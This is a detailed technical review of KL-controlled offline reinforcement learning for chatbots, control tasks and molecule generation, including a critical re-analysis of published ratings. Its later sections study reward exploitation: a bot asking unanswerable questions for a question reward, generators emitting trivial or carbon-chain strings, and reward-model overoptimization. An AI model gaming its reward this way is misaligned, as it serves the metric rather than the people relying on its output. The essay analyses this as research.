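As in the melody work, the Q-network and the target network begin as copies of the pretrained model, but this alone doesn't keep the policy close to the prior. In the 2020 experiments, networks trained without a KL penalty moved away from the prior quickly and kept moving throughout training.

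The KL penalty lowers a word's target by 0.7 if the word has a probability of 0.5 under the prior, and by 9.2 if it has a probability of 0.0001. At $c = 2$, the rarer word would need about 17 more units of task reward to make up the difference. Jaques and colleagues argued that the penalty reduces extrapolation error by favouring words that are realistic and likely to be in the recordings.

The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. The recordings came from more than 40 bots that behaved quite differently, so an ordinary English sentence can still be absent from the recordings. The network has no reward information for such a sentence, and the prior can't supply any. The prior can only make the policy fall back on ordinary conversation instead of following an error in the network's estimates.

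The penalty also affects unseen words only indirectly. Training computes a target only for the recorded word, so $\log p$ for the other 19,999 words never enters the loss in that state. Their values start close to the prior's scores because the weights were copied from the prior, and training on recorded words probably helps keep them there. G-learning would apply the prior to unseen words directly, since it multiplies by $p$ both when it estimates the next state's value and when it picks a word.

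Ψ-learning's soft maximum reduces overestimation because each Ψ-value includes $\log p$, which turns the sum inside the log-sum-exp into an average weighted by the prior. Overestimating the value of one improbable word then has little effect on the total. Jaques and colleagues attribute the reduction to avoiding a hard maximum over noisy values, but that alone would not explain it, because the log-sum-exp of a set of numbers is never smaller than their maximum.

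WOP runs the target network five times with dropout and keeps the lowest value for each word. Dropout disables a random 20% of the network's units on each pass, so the outputs vary, and their spread is a rough measure of the network's uncertainty. If the five passes value one word at 0.9 to 1.1 and another at −0.3 to 2.5, WOP uses 0.9 for the first and −0.3 for the second, even if the second has the higher average. Jaques and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to Double Q-learning that takes less computation.

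To see the size of these effects, suppose 20,000 words are equally good and equally likely under the prior, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.

| How the value of the next state is computed | Average error |
|---|---|
| Maximum | +4.0 |
| Maximum, using the lowest of five passes for each word | +1.2 |
| Log-sum-exp of Ψ-values | +0.5 |
| Log-sum-exp, using the lowest of five passes for each word | −0.95 |

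The order of operations also matters. Taking the maximum within each pass and then the lowest of the five maxima would reduce the error only from 4.0 to about 3.7.

The table overstates what dropout can do. All five passes use the same weights, so taking the minimum doesn't remove any error they share. Separately trained networks are more independent, and Fujimoto and colleagues tried ensembles of four and ten on the expert robot data, training the policy to prefer actions to which the networks gave similar values. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still didn't keep to the expert's actions. Pessimism can stop values from exploding without identifying which actions are sensible, so a chatbot with stable values can still write nonsense.

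The 2019 version also describes a prior that averages the word probabilities of several pretrained models, an idea credited to Scott Fujimoto in the acknowledgements. With this prior, a word can avoid a large penalty even if only one model gives it a high probability. If two models give a word probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the average is about 0.05, which lowers the word's target by 3.0, compared with 6.9 under the second model alone. Averaging therefore suits data from many different bots. The 2020 account of the method uses a single prior.

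Both versions give the resulting policy as $\pi(a|s) = \exp(\Psi(s,a))$, but these values need not add up to 1, as probabilities must. If three words have Ψ-values of 0, −1 and −2, their exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to 1.50. Dividing each by that sum, as the softmax in Ψ-learning does, gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The missing divisor is probably a slip in the notation, since drawing a word requires normalised probabilities.

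### Settings and length of training

The dialogue experiments used a higher temperature than the melody experiments, $c = 2$, which gave the task reward a quarter as much weight relative to the prior. They used $\gamma = 0.5$, and the target network moved 0.5% of the way toward the Q-network at each update.

Training was very short. In 2019, it lasted 800 to 1,000 batches of 32. If each item in a batch was one exchange, the network saw the 14,232 recorded exchanges about twice. The 2020 appendix reports 2,000 "epochs", with the best bots taken from epochs 1,600 and 1,800. An epoch is normally a full pass over the data. To make 2,000 passes over 45,179 exchanges in the reported 30 minutes, one graphics card would have had to process about 50,000 exchanges a second. "Epoch" almost certainly means "batch" here, so the network saw the data a little more than once.

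Stopping this early is itself a constraint, because a few updates can't move the network's weights far from where they started. Jaques and colleagues tried three stopping points for each bot and chose among them by chatting with the resulting versions.

### Drawing candidates from the prior instead

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup addressed extrapolation error differently, with Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). They designed it for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint. A generative model learns which actions the recordings contain in each kind of state and proposes several candidates. A second network, the perturbation model, adjusts each candidate by at most a set amount $\Phi$ to raise its estimated value. BCQ then takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. To compute training targets, it combines the estimates of two Q-networks, weighting the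 lower by 0.75 and the higher by 0.25.

BCQ imitates the recordings when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. In the robot experiments, it was the only method that matched or beat the data-gathering policy on every task. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simple version with a table of values does at least as well as that policy from any recorded state, provided that actions have fully predictable results. The guarantee doesn't cover conversation, because people's replies aren't predictable.

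Jaques and colleagues adapted BCQ to words as discrete BCQ (DBCQ). The pretrained language model proposes candidate words, the Q-network picks the one with the highest value, and the dropout minimum makes the targets pessimistic. DBCQ and WOP use the same prior, but DBCQ uses it only to limit the choice of words, while WOP also trains the values to include it.

DBCQ's messages were varied but close to random. Jaques and colleagues explained that its Q-network drifts away from the prior during training, until its values for ordinary language are meaningless. Picking the highest of several meaningless values then favours strange words. For example, suppose the language model gives 10% of its probability at each position to words that would sound odd there. Ordinary sampling would produce a ten-word message with no odd words 35% of the time. If DBCQ draws ten candidates per position and errors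 have inflated the values of odd words, it avoids an odd word only when all ten candidates are ordinary. That would happen at all ten positions about three times in 100,000.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out the perturbation model and that BCQ may need it to perform well. The model has no obvious equivalent for words, though, because a word can't be adjusted slightly. Its omission is also unlikely to explain the strange words, since in the original experiments on expert data, BCQ got worse as the permitted adjustment grew.

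A more serious reservation is that a better discrete version exists. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) dropped the sampling and kept only actions whose probability exceeds 30% of the most likely action's. If the most likely word has a probability of 0.2, every other word needs more than 0.06, so at most 14 words remain and the many improbable ones are excluded. The 2019 paper called the earlier adaptation naïve, although Jaques and colleagues thank Fujimoto for approving it. The 2020 dialogue experiments still used DBCQ, so they don't show that KL control is better than the threshold version.

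### Tests outside dialogue

The 2020 appendix compares the methods on two small control tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm). An ordinary Q-learner first practised for 20,000 steps. The offline methods then learned from its experience in one of four forms:

- all 20,000 steps
- a moving window of the latest 1,000 steps, in their original order
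- the last 10,000 steps, when it had mastered the task
- steps from a learner that acted at random 30% of the time

Jaques and colleagues ran each method 50 times per condition and plotted the scores but did not list them. On CartPole, WOP did best in all four conditions, ahead of Batch Q, DBCQ, plain imitation and the original learner. Batch Q failed when it had only expert data, just as DDPG had failed on the hopping robot. Imitation did poorly on noisy data, and the noise also hurt DBCQ because it draws its candidate actions from the imitated behaviour.

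However, the version of WOP in these tests differs from the dialogue method. It gives $\log p$ a weight of 0.5 and the entropy term a weight of 0.1, whereas a true KL penalty weights them equally. For a single choice, the ideal policy under these weights is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto p(a|s)^5\,e^{10\,r(s,a)}.$$

Raising the prior to the fifth power makes its most likely action even more likely. If noise was the learner's only source of error, it picked the right one of CartPole's two actions 85% of the time, or odds of 5.7 to 1. The fifth power turns these into about 5,800 to 1. WOP could therefore beat plain imitation on noisy data just by choosing the most common action, even if its value estimates contributed nothing. The Acrobot experiment used the ordinary Q-learning loss, so it didn't test the soft maximum.

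KL control did less well in an independent 2019 benchmark. Fujimoto and colleagues ran it with Ψ-learning on nine Atari games, using ten million steps recorded from one partly trained player. They kept $c = 2$ and the five dropout passes. KL control often started strongly, then collapsed as its value estimates kept falling. It performed well on Enduro and Seaquest, where the estimates stayed stable. The threshold version of BCQ beat it on every game, but on most games BCQ only matched how the recorded player performed without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that KL control was not robust to changes in its settings or task, though they said more tuning might have stabilised it.

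The discount may explain part of the collapse, though the benchmark didn't test this. The Atari experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, while the dialogue experiments used 0.5. If the dropout minimum lowers each state's value by 1, the total error levels off at −99 in Atari but at −1 in dialogue. Underestimation that was harmless over a few words could therefore have outweighed the rewards in a long game.

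In both the control tasks and the Atari games, the prior was trained on the same recordings that supplied the rewards. The chatbots' prior was trained on a much larger body of text, so it could assign a low probability to an ungrammatical sentence even if nothing like it appeared in the recorded chats. The control and Atari experiments did not test that advantage.

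## Did people prefer the KL-controlled chatbots?

In live trials in 2019 and 2020, people rated the KL-controlled chatbots higher on average than any bot tuned with another offline method, but they rated the original untuned networks higher still. In both years, the best KL-controlled bot scored 3.9 points lower than the network it was tuned from, on a scale from 5 to 35.

### The two trials

For the 2019 trial, Jaques and colleagues recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who gave 718 ratings after chatting with each bot for at least three turns. In 2020, they recruited 80 workers, who each rated seven or eight bots after at least six turns with each, giving 600 ratings in total and 40 for each bot. Workers could type whatever they liked, which makes a live chat a harder test than the control tasks and games.

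The total rating is the sum of the site's five seven-point scores, which include quality and empathy, so its midpoint is 20. No bot's average reached 20 in either year.

The trials included two KL-controlled bots. KL-control Ψ is the full Way Off-Policy method, while KL-control Q has the same KL penalty but uses the ordinary Q-learning maximum. The other tuned bots were DBCQ, which chooses among words sampled from the prior, and two versions of Batch Q, one with the dropout minimum and one without it.

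The 2020 bots all started from plain VHRED. The 2019 bots started from VHRED-EI, a version that has about 20 million more weights and also learned to track the emotion and meaning of the conversation. The appendix to the 2020 paper lists the 2019 scores next to the untuned VHRED-EI's score. The table gives each bot's average total score with its 95% confidence interval.

| Bot | 2019 total | 2020 total |
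|---|---|---|
| Untuned network | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| KL-control Ψ | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |
| KL-control Q | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 ± 1.55 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |
| Batch Q with dropout minimum | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
| Batch Q | 10.92 ± 1.58 (printed as 11.91) | 8.70 ± 0.97 |

Both papers print Batch Q's 2019 total as 11.91, but its five scores add up to 10.92. The misprint puts Batch Q ahead of the version with the dropout minimum, when it was really slightly behind.

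### How much the KL penalty helped

KL-control Q scored 2.8 to 3.5 points higher than the two Batch Q bots, depending on the year and the version. The dropout minimum by itself added only 0.7 points in 2020 and 0.15 in 2019, well within sampling error. Most of the improvement over ordinary Q-learning therefore came from the KL penalty.

Neither trial showed which of the two KL-controlled bots people preferred. Ψ led by 0.7 points in 2019 and Q by 0.9 in 2020, but each bot had so few ratings that chance could easily produce a difference of 2 points. Listeners had also rated melodies from the corresponding two methods about equally.

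Jaques and colleagues used an analysis of variance to compare the 2020 totals of the KL-controlled bots with those of the Batch Q bots and DBCQ. This method tests whether group averages differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. They reported a significant result (F = 7.328, p < .005) and concluded that the KL-controlled bots were better.

The published averages give an F of about 7.4 if the bots are grouped into KL control, Batch Q and DBCQ. If that was the test, a significant result shows that the three group averages aren't all equal, but not which ones differ. The intervals alone make KL control's lead over Batch Q clear. Its lead over DBCQ is less certain in 2020, when the two KL-controlled bots together beat DBCQ by 1.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.7 if the ratings are treated as independent. In 2019 the lead was 3.7, with a margin of 2.0, so the two years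 together favour KL control over DBCQ fairly strongly.

The analysis left out the untuned network, so it can't show that tuning improved the chatbot. In their abstract, Jaques and colleagues accurately claim a significant improvement over existing offline methods. But they end it by calling the method "viable for improving any existing generative dialog model", even though people rated both models in these trials lower after tuning.

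### Batch Q and the question reward

In one published chat, a user greets Batch Q with "hey, what's up?" The bot answers "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", asks how the user works "for you", and breaks off mid-phrase. The user still agrees to talk. In its next message, the bot asks another meaningless question and adds "you are so good for you".

Jaques and colleagues gave one chat with Batch Q as an example of reward exploitation, because the model asked a question in every turn and used the maximum number of tokens in every message. One of its questions, "Where did you get??", earned the full question reward even though a person could not answer it.

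That account explains the questions better than it explains the length. None of the rewards directly favors long messages, and once a message contains a question word and a question mark, a second question adds no reward. Training may have credited the reward to every word of a message, so that longer messages collected it more often. Or Batch Q may have overestimated the value of continuing. A message ends only when the bot picks the end token or reaches the limit of 30 tokens, so if errors have inflated the values of other words, the bot will keep writing until it reaches the limit.

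In the 2020 ratings, people scored Batch Q poorly for diversity (1.15 on average) and relatedness (1.23), close to the lowest possible score of 1. Its fluency score was surprisingly high at 2.85, almost equal to KL-control Q's 2.88. In 2019, Batch Q scored 2.36 for fluency, while the KL-controlled bots scored 3.24 and 3.73. So only the 2019 trial supports the idea that people found the bots' language more natural with the penalty.

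The fluency scores also conflict with the 2020 paper's statement that the dropout minimum modestly improved fluency. In the 2020 ratings, fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15 when Batch Q used the minimum. The statement fits the 2019 ratings, where fluency rose from 2.36 to 2.46.

### Polite and cheerful bots

A KL-controlled bot answered the same greeting with "hey, i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best." The user thanked it and called the message very sweet. The bot then said twice in one sentence that it was so excited, the second time "to meet new people". It didn't ask any questions. Its sentences were ordinary English, but it ignored the user's question and thanks.

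After training, Jaques and colleagues noticed that many of the bots had become more polite, supportive and cheerful, so they wrote lists of phrases to measure the change. "Have a great day" counts as polite, "you'll be fine" as supportive, and "excited" and "the best" as cheerful. Because they wrote the lists after seeing the bots' language, the counts describe the change but don't test a prediction.

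The bots trained to make users laugh also became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others. People type "haha" in response to kind remarks as well as jokes, and a small network learns an encouraging phrase much more easily than a joke that fits the conversation.

In 2020, the KL-controlled bots also drew more positive reactions from new users than the untuned VHRED did. Jaques and colleagues scored the users' replies for signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment and laughter, and called this score the human reward. Getting a happy reply is harder than writing a happy message, because the bot doesn't control what the user writes. Measured in standard deviations from the average, KL-control Ψ scored 0.25 and KL-control Q 0.10, compared with 0.01 for Batch Q, −0.04 for the untuned VHRED and −0.20 for DBCQ.

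The paper gives no intervals for these differences, so it isn't clear how reliable they are. If each average comes from 40 independent conversations, the averages of two equally good bots could easily differ by 0.4 by chance. The 2019 trial adds little support, because all six bots scored between −0.05 and 0.03, and KL-control Ψ and Batch Q with the dropout minimum both scored 0.03.

### The untuned network did better

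The next table breaks down the 2020 ratings.

| Score (1–7) | Untuned VHRED | KL-control Q | KL-control Ψ | DBCQ | Batch Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.65 | 2.23 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| Fluency | 3.83 | 2.88 | 2.73 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| Diversity | 4.05 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 3.22 | 1.15 |
| Relatedness | 2.43 | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| Empathy | 3.08 | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 2.18 |

The untuned network beat every bot tuned on the combined reward on all five scores. Its lead over KL-control Q in total rating was 3.85 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead in quality was 0.42, with a margin of 0.64, which is too small to be sure of. In 2019, quality fell by more than 0.7, a clear difference. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their 2019 paper that quality ratings did not improve on the prior.

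VHRED was not a strong baseline. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), a related study by Saleh, Jaques and colleagues on the same website, includes a chat with an untuned VHRED. When the user asked how it was, the bot replied that it was in its third year of high school and had been looking for a job for about a year. The user wished it luck, and the bot then asked about the most dangerous thing the user had ever done. Each message is fluent and says something new, but the conversation doesn't develop. This fits the 2020 ratings, in which VHRED scored much higher on fluency and diversity than on relatedness.

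Relatedness fell slightly after tuning, even though the 2020 reward gave a weight of 0.30 to similarity between the bot's response and the user's message. Fluency fell by about one point under both forms of KL control. The penalty was supposed to preserve what the network had learned about language from millions of words of text, but judging by fluency, it preserved only part of it.

Empathy was the only 2019 score on which a tuned model did about as well as the untuned one. KL-control Ψ averaged 3.47, compared with 3.45 for the untuned VHRED-EI. Its reward included the user's sentiment and laughter, so a warmer tone may have made up for losses elsewhere. But KL-control Q was trained on the same rewards and scored only 2.56.

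### Repetition, little data and incomplete rewards

Diversity accounts for the largest part of the gap between the untuned network and the KL-controlled bots, about 36% for KL-control Q in 2020 and 47% for KL-control Ψ in 2019. The transcripts are consistent with this, since all the tuned bots repeated words more than VHRED did, both within messages and across a conversation, even though the 2020 reward penalised repetition.

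Jaques and colleagues suggested that there were too few recordings, and that the bots had therefore settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. If only a few recorded messages drew laughter, a network can raise its expected reward by writing similar messages in every chat.

The 2020 bots learned from about three times as many exchanges as the 2019 bots, but the best one still fell just as far short of the network it started from. This comparison is rough because the rewards and the starting network had also changed. Even 45,000 exchanges is a small number for a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

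The bots' short memory probably made repetition worse. The network receives at most five previous messages as input, including the user's. By the end of a six-turn chat, the input no longer includes the bot's opening message, so the network can't use it to avoid a repeat. VHRED has the same limit and still scored 4.05 for diversity. The limit matters most when a network has narrowed to a few messages, because one that produces many different messages will rarely repeat one by accident.

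A stronger reward for variety didn't fully solve the problem either. One of the 2020 bots was trained only to avoid repetition, and people rated its diversity 2.95, still 1.1 points below the untuned VHRED. Some of the loss must come from the tuning itself, whatever the reward. The ratings may understate the loss, because workers judged diversity from one conversation with each bot. The repetition reward also counts repeated words only within one conversation, so a bot could greet every user with the same sentence without scoring worse on either measure.

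In the 2020 trial, the tuned bots and VHRED shared an architecture and a starting point, so the extra repetition came from the tuning. Chatbots can also repeat themselves without reinforcement learning. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, a Transformer chatbot asks a user "what kind of stuff do you listen to?", gets an answer, and asks exactly the same question again.

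Jaques and colleagues' other explanation was that their rewards were insufficient to raise quality ratings, at least with the data they had, and probably didn't cover everything that makes a good conversation. They proposed rewards computed over many turns. Such rewards would also need a longer horizon than $\gamma = 0.5$ allows.

### Happy replies and low ratings

People replied more warmly to the KL-controlled bots than to the untuned VHRED, but rated them lower and gave them fewer votes. In 2020, the untuned VHRED had the highest vote score, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for KL-control Q and 0.04 for KL-control Ψ.

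Neither trial shows any sign that bots which drew happier replies were rated more highly. Each year's tables cover 14 bots: the untuned network, the five tuned on combined rewards and eight that each trained on a single reward. Across these bots, the correlation between the human reward and the total rating is −0.12 in 2019 and 0.03 in 2020. The correlation between votes and the total rating is 0.88 and 0.74. These figures are imprecise with only 14 bots, and votes are more likely to correlate with the rating because the same person gives both.

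Politeness is a likely reason. Most people will thank a bot that wishes them a great day, and a sentiment score counts the thanks as enjoyment, though the same people can find the conversation dull by the sixth turn. Jaques and colleagues rightly warned in 2019 that the rewards were an imperfect proxy for quality, and this applies to measuring success as well as to training.

### One reward at a time

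Jaques and colleagues also used KL-control Ψ to train eight bots on one reward each, as they had in 2019. The table shows the total ratings, and the last row is for the bot trained on the combined reward.

| Reward | 2019 total | 2020 total |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Bot questions | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Manual votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
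| User laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 12.43 ± 1.75 | 12.85 ± 1.77 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 ± 1.44 | – |
| Sentiment transition | 13.60 ± 1.63 | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 ± 1.84 | – |
| Least repetition | – | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
| Word overlap with the user | – | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Bot sentiment | – | 12.05 ± 1.91 |
| All rewards combined | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |

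The bot rewarded for user sentiment ranked first in 2019, and the bot rewarded for avoiding repetition ranked first in 2020. Neither ranking is very reliable. In 2020, the averages for the eight single-reward bots had a standard deviation of 1.1, and each average had a sampling error of about 1.0, so they would have varied about this much even if all eight bots had been equally good. The spread in 2019 was only slightly larger than chance would give. The 2020 winner is less surprising, since repetition was the main complaint about the other bots.

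Training on votes had no obvious benefit. The bot trained on them had an unremarkable total in both years and attracted no more votes than the average bot. Jaques and colleagues blamed this on the small number of votes in the recordings.

They also concluded that implicit signals work better than votes. Jaques's MIT doctoral thesis, *Social and Affective Machine Learning* (2019), also claims that learning from people's emotional signals is more effective than asking them to label their preferences. The 2019 trial supports this for user sentiment, which beat votes by 2.4 points. The 2020 trial doesn't support it, because the bot trained on votes scored slightly higher than the bots trained on user sentiment and user laughter. Only the bots trained on word overlap and least repetition beat it, and neither of those rewards depends on how a user reacts.

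In 2020, all eight single-reward bots scored higher than the bot that used the same algorithm with all the rewards combined, averaging 14.0 compared with its 11.3. Seven of the eight also beat KL-control Q. In 2019, by contrast, only the bots trained on user sentiment and on bot questions scored higher than the combined-reward bot.

One possible explanation, which Jaques and colleagues didn't test, is that the single-reward bots stayed closer to VHRED. If each reward kept its weight of 0.10 or 0.15 from the combined total, it would have been small next to the KL penalty. The bots would then have changed less, and people liked the unchanged network best. If each reward had a weight of 1 instead, this explanation fails, and conflict between the rewards becomes more plausible. Measuring each bot's KL divergence from VHRED would help decide between the two explanations. The 2019 result differed,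 which is a reason for caution about both.

None of the single-reward bots scored higher than the same year's untuned network. Six of the eight in 2020 fell short by no more than the margin of error, so training on one reward may have lowered their overall ratings little or not at all. The other two, trained on sentence similarity and on the bot's own sentiment, scored clearly lower.

### Setting a tone

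Jaques and colleagues answered the poor ratings by pointing out that many applications need a chatbot to be appropriate, positive and polite, even if some users then enjoy the conversation less. A company that runs a support line, for example, might accept duller replies to get a bot that never sounds hostile.

The trial showed that the method can set a bot's tone. The bot rewarded for positive sentiment in its own messages wrote more positively than VHRED and VHRED-EI, and users responded to it more positively too. Jaques and colleagues took this as evidence that a reward controls a bot's tone better than the extra emotion training in VHRED-EI. The comparison strongly favoured the rewarded bot, though, because VHRED-EI had learned to recognise emotion in messages but had not been trained to write positively.

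The bot's cheerfulness also came with low ratings. In 2020 it had the best human reward of the eight single-reward bots, at 0.14, but the lowest total rating, and people gave it only 1.88 for diversity. The workers didn't rate politeness or appropriateness in either trial, so the case for accepting these low ratings rests on automatic sentiment scores and phrase counts.

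## Can a network still exploit its rewards while the KL penalty is in force?

The molecule experiment in the 2017 paper is a better test of reward exploitation under a KL penalty than Batch Q's meaningless questions, because the Batch Q bot trained without that penalty. Jaques and colleagues had to write extra penalties by hand to stop the network from earning reward with worthless strings. Even then, the tuned network generated simpler and less drug-like molecules than the untuned one.

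### Molecules written as strings

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in SMILES notation. Letters stand for atoms, brackets mark branches, and a repeated digit marks the two ends of a ring. Amphetamine is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1. Jaques and colleagues trained a network on such strings with the same settings as the melody network, then tuned it to write more valid molecules with better properties.

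RDKit, an open-source chemistry library, supplied the rewards. The network earned them for valid strings, ease of synthesis, drug-likeness (the QED score), and logP, the logarithm of the ratio of a substance's concentration in oily octanol to its concentration in water. It lost reward for carbon rings with more than six atoms, a penalty taken from earlier work.

The network could exploit this reward by repeatedly writing "N", the string for ammonia, or by writing a long carbon chain, "CCCCC…", which has an unrealistically high logP. After noticing this, the researchers added penalties for any string shorter than the shortest in the training data and for any run of carbon atoms longer than the longest there.

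The final training used $\gamma = 0.95$ and a temperature of $c = 2.85$. Jaques and colleagues chose this temperature because it gave more valid molecules with good scores and still encouraged variety, though they reported no measure of variety. They compared 100,000 strings from each network.

| Measure | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
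| Mean drug-likeness (QED) | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Mean synthesis penalty (closer to zero is easier) | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Mean ring penalty | −0.096 | −0.001 |

The gain in valid strings was small, but logP rose by 2.14, which means that the typical molecule favoured octanol over water about 140 times more strongly than before. A higher logP is not always better, because a drug also has to dissolve in water.

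Drug-likeness fell even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explained that the tuned network wrote simplistic molecules with more carbon, because simple strings are more likely to be valid and tend to score well on logP and ease of synthesis. One of its molecules is a single ring with a short tail, whereas their example from the untuned network also has a chlorine atom and a sulphur group. They suggested a larger reward for drug-likeness (QED). The new penalties couldn't prevent this because they applied only to strings more extreme than anything in the training data.

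The discount may also have favoured short strings. RDKit can evaluate a molecule only when its string is complete, so most of the reward presumably came with the last character. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward given at the last character is worth 63% of its value at the first character of a ten-character string and 14% at the first character of a 40-character string.

The paper doesn't make clear when the "N" and carbon strings appeared. Jaques and colleagues mention them while describing how they built the reward, before they describe the final training. They don't give the temperature of the run that produced them or say whether it included the prior. The simple molecules are stronger evidence because they came from the final network, with the prior and all the penalties in place.

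It is also unclear whether that network used Ψ-learning, as stated in the text, or Q-learning, as labeled in the results table. If the label is right, the network's reward included the log-prior term but not the entropy term that completes the KL penalty.

### The price of an exploit

Even a complete KL penalty may not prevent a network from exploiting its rewards, because the optimum of KL control is $q \propto p\,e^{r/c}$, and a large enough reward can outweigh a low prior probability. Suppose a worthless string has a prior probability of one in a million and $r/c = 20$, while all other strings have zero reward. Its unnormalized weight is $10^{-6} \times e^{20}$, or about 485, while the others total about 1, so it makes up 99.8% of the output. If the penalty weight $c$ doubles, $r/c$ falls to 10, the string's unnormalized weight falls to 0.022, and its share falls to about 2%.

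The string takes half of the output when $r/c = 13.8$, which is also the KL divergence, in nats, of a policy that writes nothing else. The penalty for each exploit is therefore finite, and a large enough reward outweighs it. The divergence depends only on how unlikely the string is under the prior, not on how bad the string is. It is 6.9 nats for a string with a prior probability of one in a thousand, so degenerate strings that are already likely under the prior are penalized least. G-learning's repeated notes fit this pattern. The chatbots' repetition fits it less well, since their untuned network repeated itself less.

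The molecule network's prior made carbon highly likely, so long carbon chains were an easy way to exploit the reward. Suppose the prior gives each further carbon a probability of 0.9, and each one adds 0.4 to the reward through logP. At $c = 2.85$, every extra carbon multiplies the chain's probability weight by $0.9 \times e^{0.4/2.85}$, or 1.04. Longer chains are then always more likely, and only a length limit stops them. At $c = 4$ the factor is 0.99, and longer chains become rarer. The handwritten penalty on carbon runs solves the problem at either value of $c$, because the reward no longer grows with the chain.

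*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, starts from the same formula and points out that exploitation arises only where the reward ranks a worse output above a better one. It therefore proposes a gated and adaptive penalty.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies language models whose rewards come from automatic checks of their answers. It concludes that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees that exploitation stays low only if exploits are rare under the prior and the policy stays very close to it.

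A policy's KL divergence from the prior limits how often it can exploit the reward. If the prior does so in one output out of 1,000, a policy within 0.01 nats of it can do so in at most 0.8% of its outputs, but a policy within 1 nat can reach 22%. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer under the prior, the limit at 1 nat would still be about 9.5%, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the prior's probabilities.

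### A molecule generator with a bounded score

In *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017) anchored a molecule generator to a prior in a different way. They had read of the exploits and wanted to avoid both the handwritten rules and the overly simple molecules. Their prior was a much larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units, trained on 1.5 million molecules. Before any tuning, 94% of the strings it generated were valid, so the low validity in the earlier experiment probably came from its small prior.

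They gave each complete string $A$ a score $S(A)$ between −1 and 1, and trained the tuned network, which they called the Agent, to minimise

$$\big[\log p(A) + \sigma S(A) - \log \pi(A)\big]^2,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the weight of the score. They presented this as a new cost function, but it leads to KL control. For strings that the Agent samples itself, the average gradient of this loss is proportional to the gradient of the KL-control objective, with $\sigma S$ in place of $r/c$.

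Their first task was to generate molecules without sulphur. A valid molecule without sulphur scored 1, an invalid string 0 and a molecule with sulphur −1. They compared the Agent with REINFORCE trained on the score alone, and with REINFORCE trained on the log-prior reward, which is the score plus the log-probability under the prior. The second comparison also tests what the entropy term adds.

| Average over 12,800 strings | Prior | Agent | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with log-prior reward |
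|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 94% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 585 | 232 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Aromatic rings | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

With REINFORCE alone, the model soon generated strings that were mostly "C". The log-prior reward stopped this, because such strings are improbable under the prior, but the model then generated small, simple molecules instead. The Agent avoided sulphur and otherwise closely matched the prior on the properties measured.

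The small molecules resemble those in Jaques and colleagues' 2017 experiment, which gives the Q label some support but doesn't prove it, since their reward favoured simple molecules under either algorithm. One result also fits the theory poorly. When Olivecrona and colleagues added an entropy term to the log-prior reward, the network became worse at writing valid strings. With the right weight, that term should have turned the method into KL control, so the weight or their entropy estimate may have been wrong.

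Avoiding sulphur is easy because about two thirds of the prior's molecules already contain none. The bounded score also helped limit exploitation. At $\sigma = 2$, the best score can raise a string's odds relative to the worst by a factor of only $e^4$, or about 55. A carbon chain scores no higher than any other valid molecule without sulphur.

With a larger $\sigma$, a very rare string can become a large share of the output even when the score is bounded. In another task, Olivecrona and colleagues rewarded similarity to the drug celecoxib at $\sigma = 15$, after removing celecoxib and its close relatives from the training data. The resulting prior gave the drug a probability of about one in 220 million. After 1,000 steps, about a third of the Agent's output was celecoxib, and another third was a near copy that scored slightly lower but was more likely under the prior. Celecoxib was the target,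 but an exploit with the same score and prior probability would have become just as common.

Their last task used a learned reward, a classifier that predicts whether a molecule acts on a dopamine receptor. The share of predicted actives rose from 2% to 96%, which by itself could mean that the Agent was exploiting the classifier's errors. But the Agent also became about 300 times as likely to write a known active molecule that neither the classifier nor the prior had trained on, so at least part of the improvement was real, though most of the new molecules remain untested.

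### How far a policy can safely move

Learned rewards later became standard for language models, and researchers could then measure exploitation against distance from the prior. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used GPT-3 models, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then tuned a language model on a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

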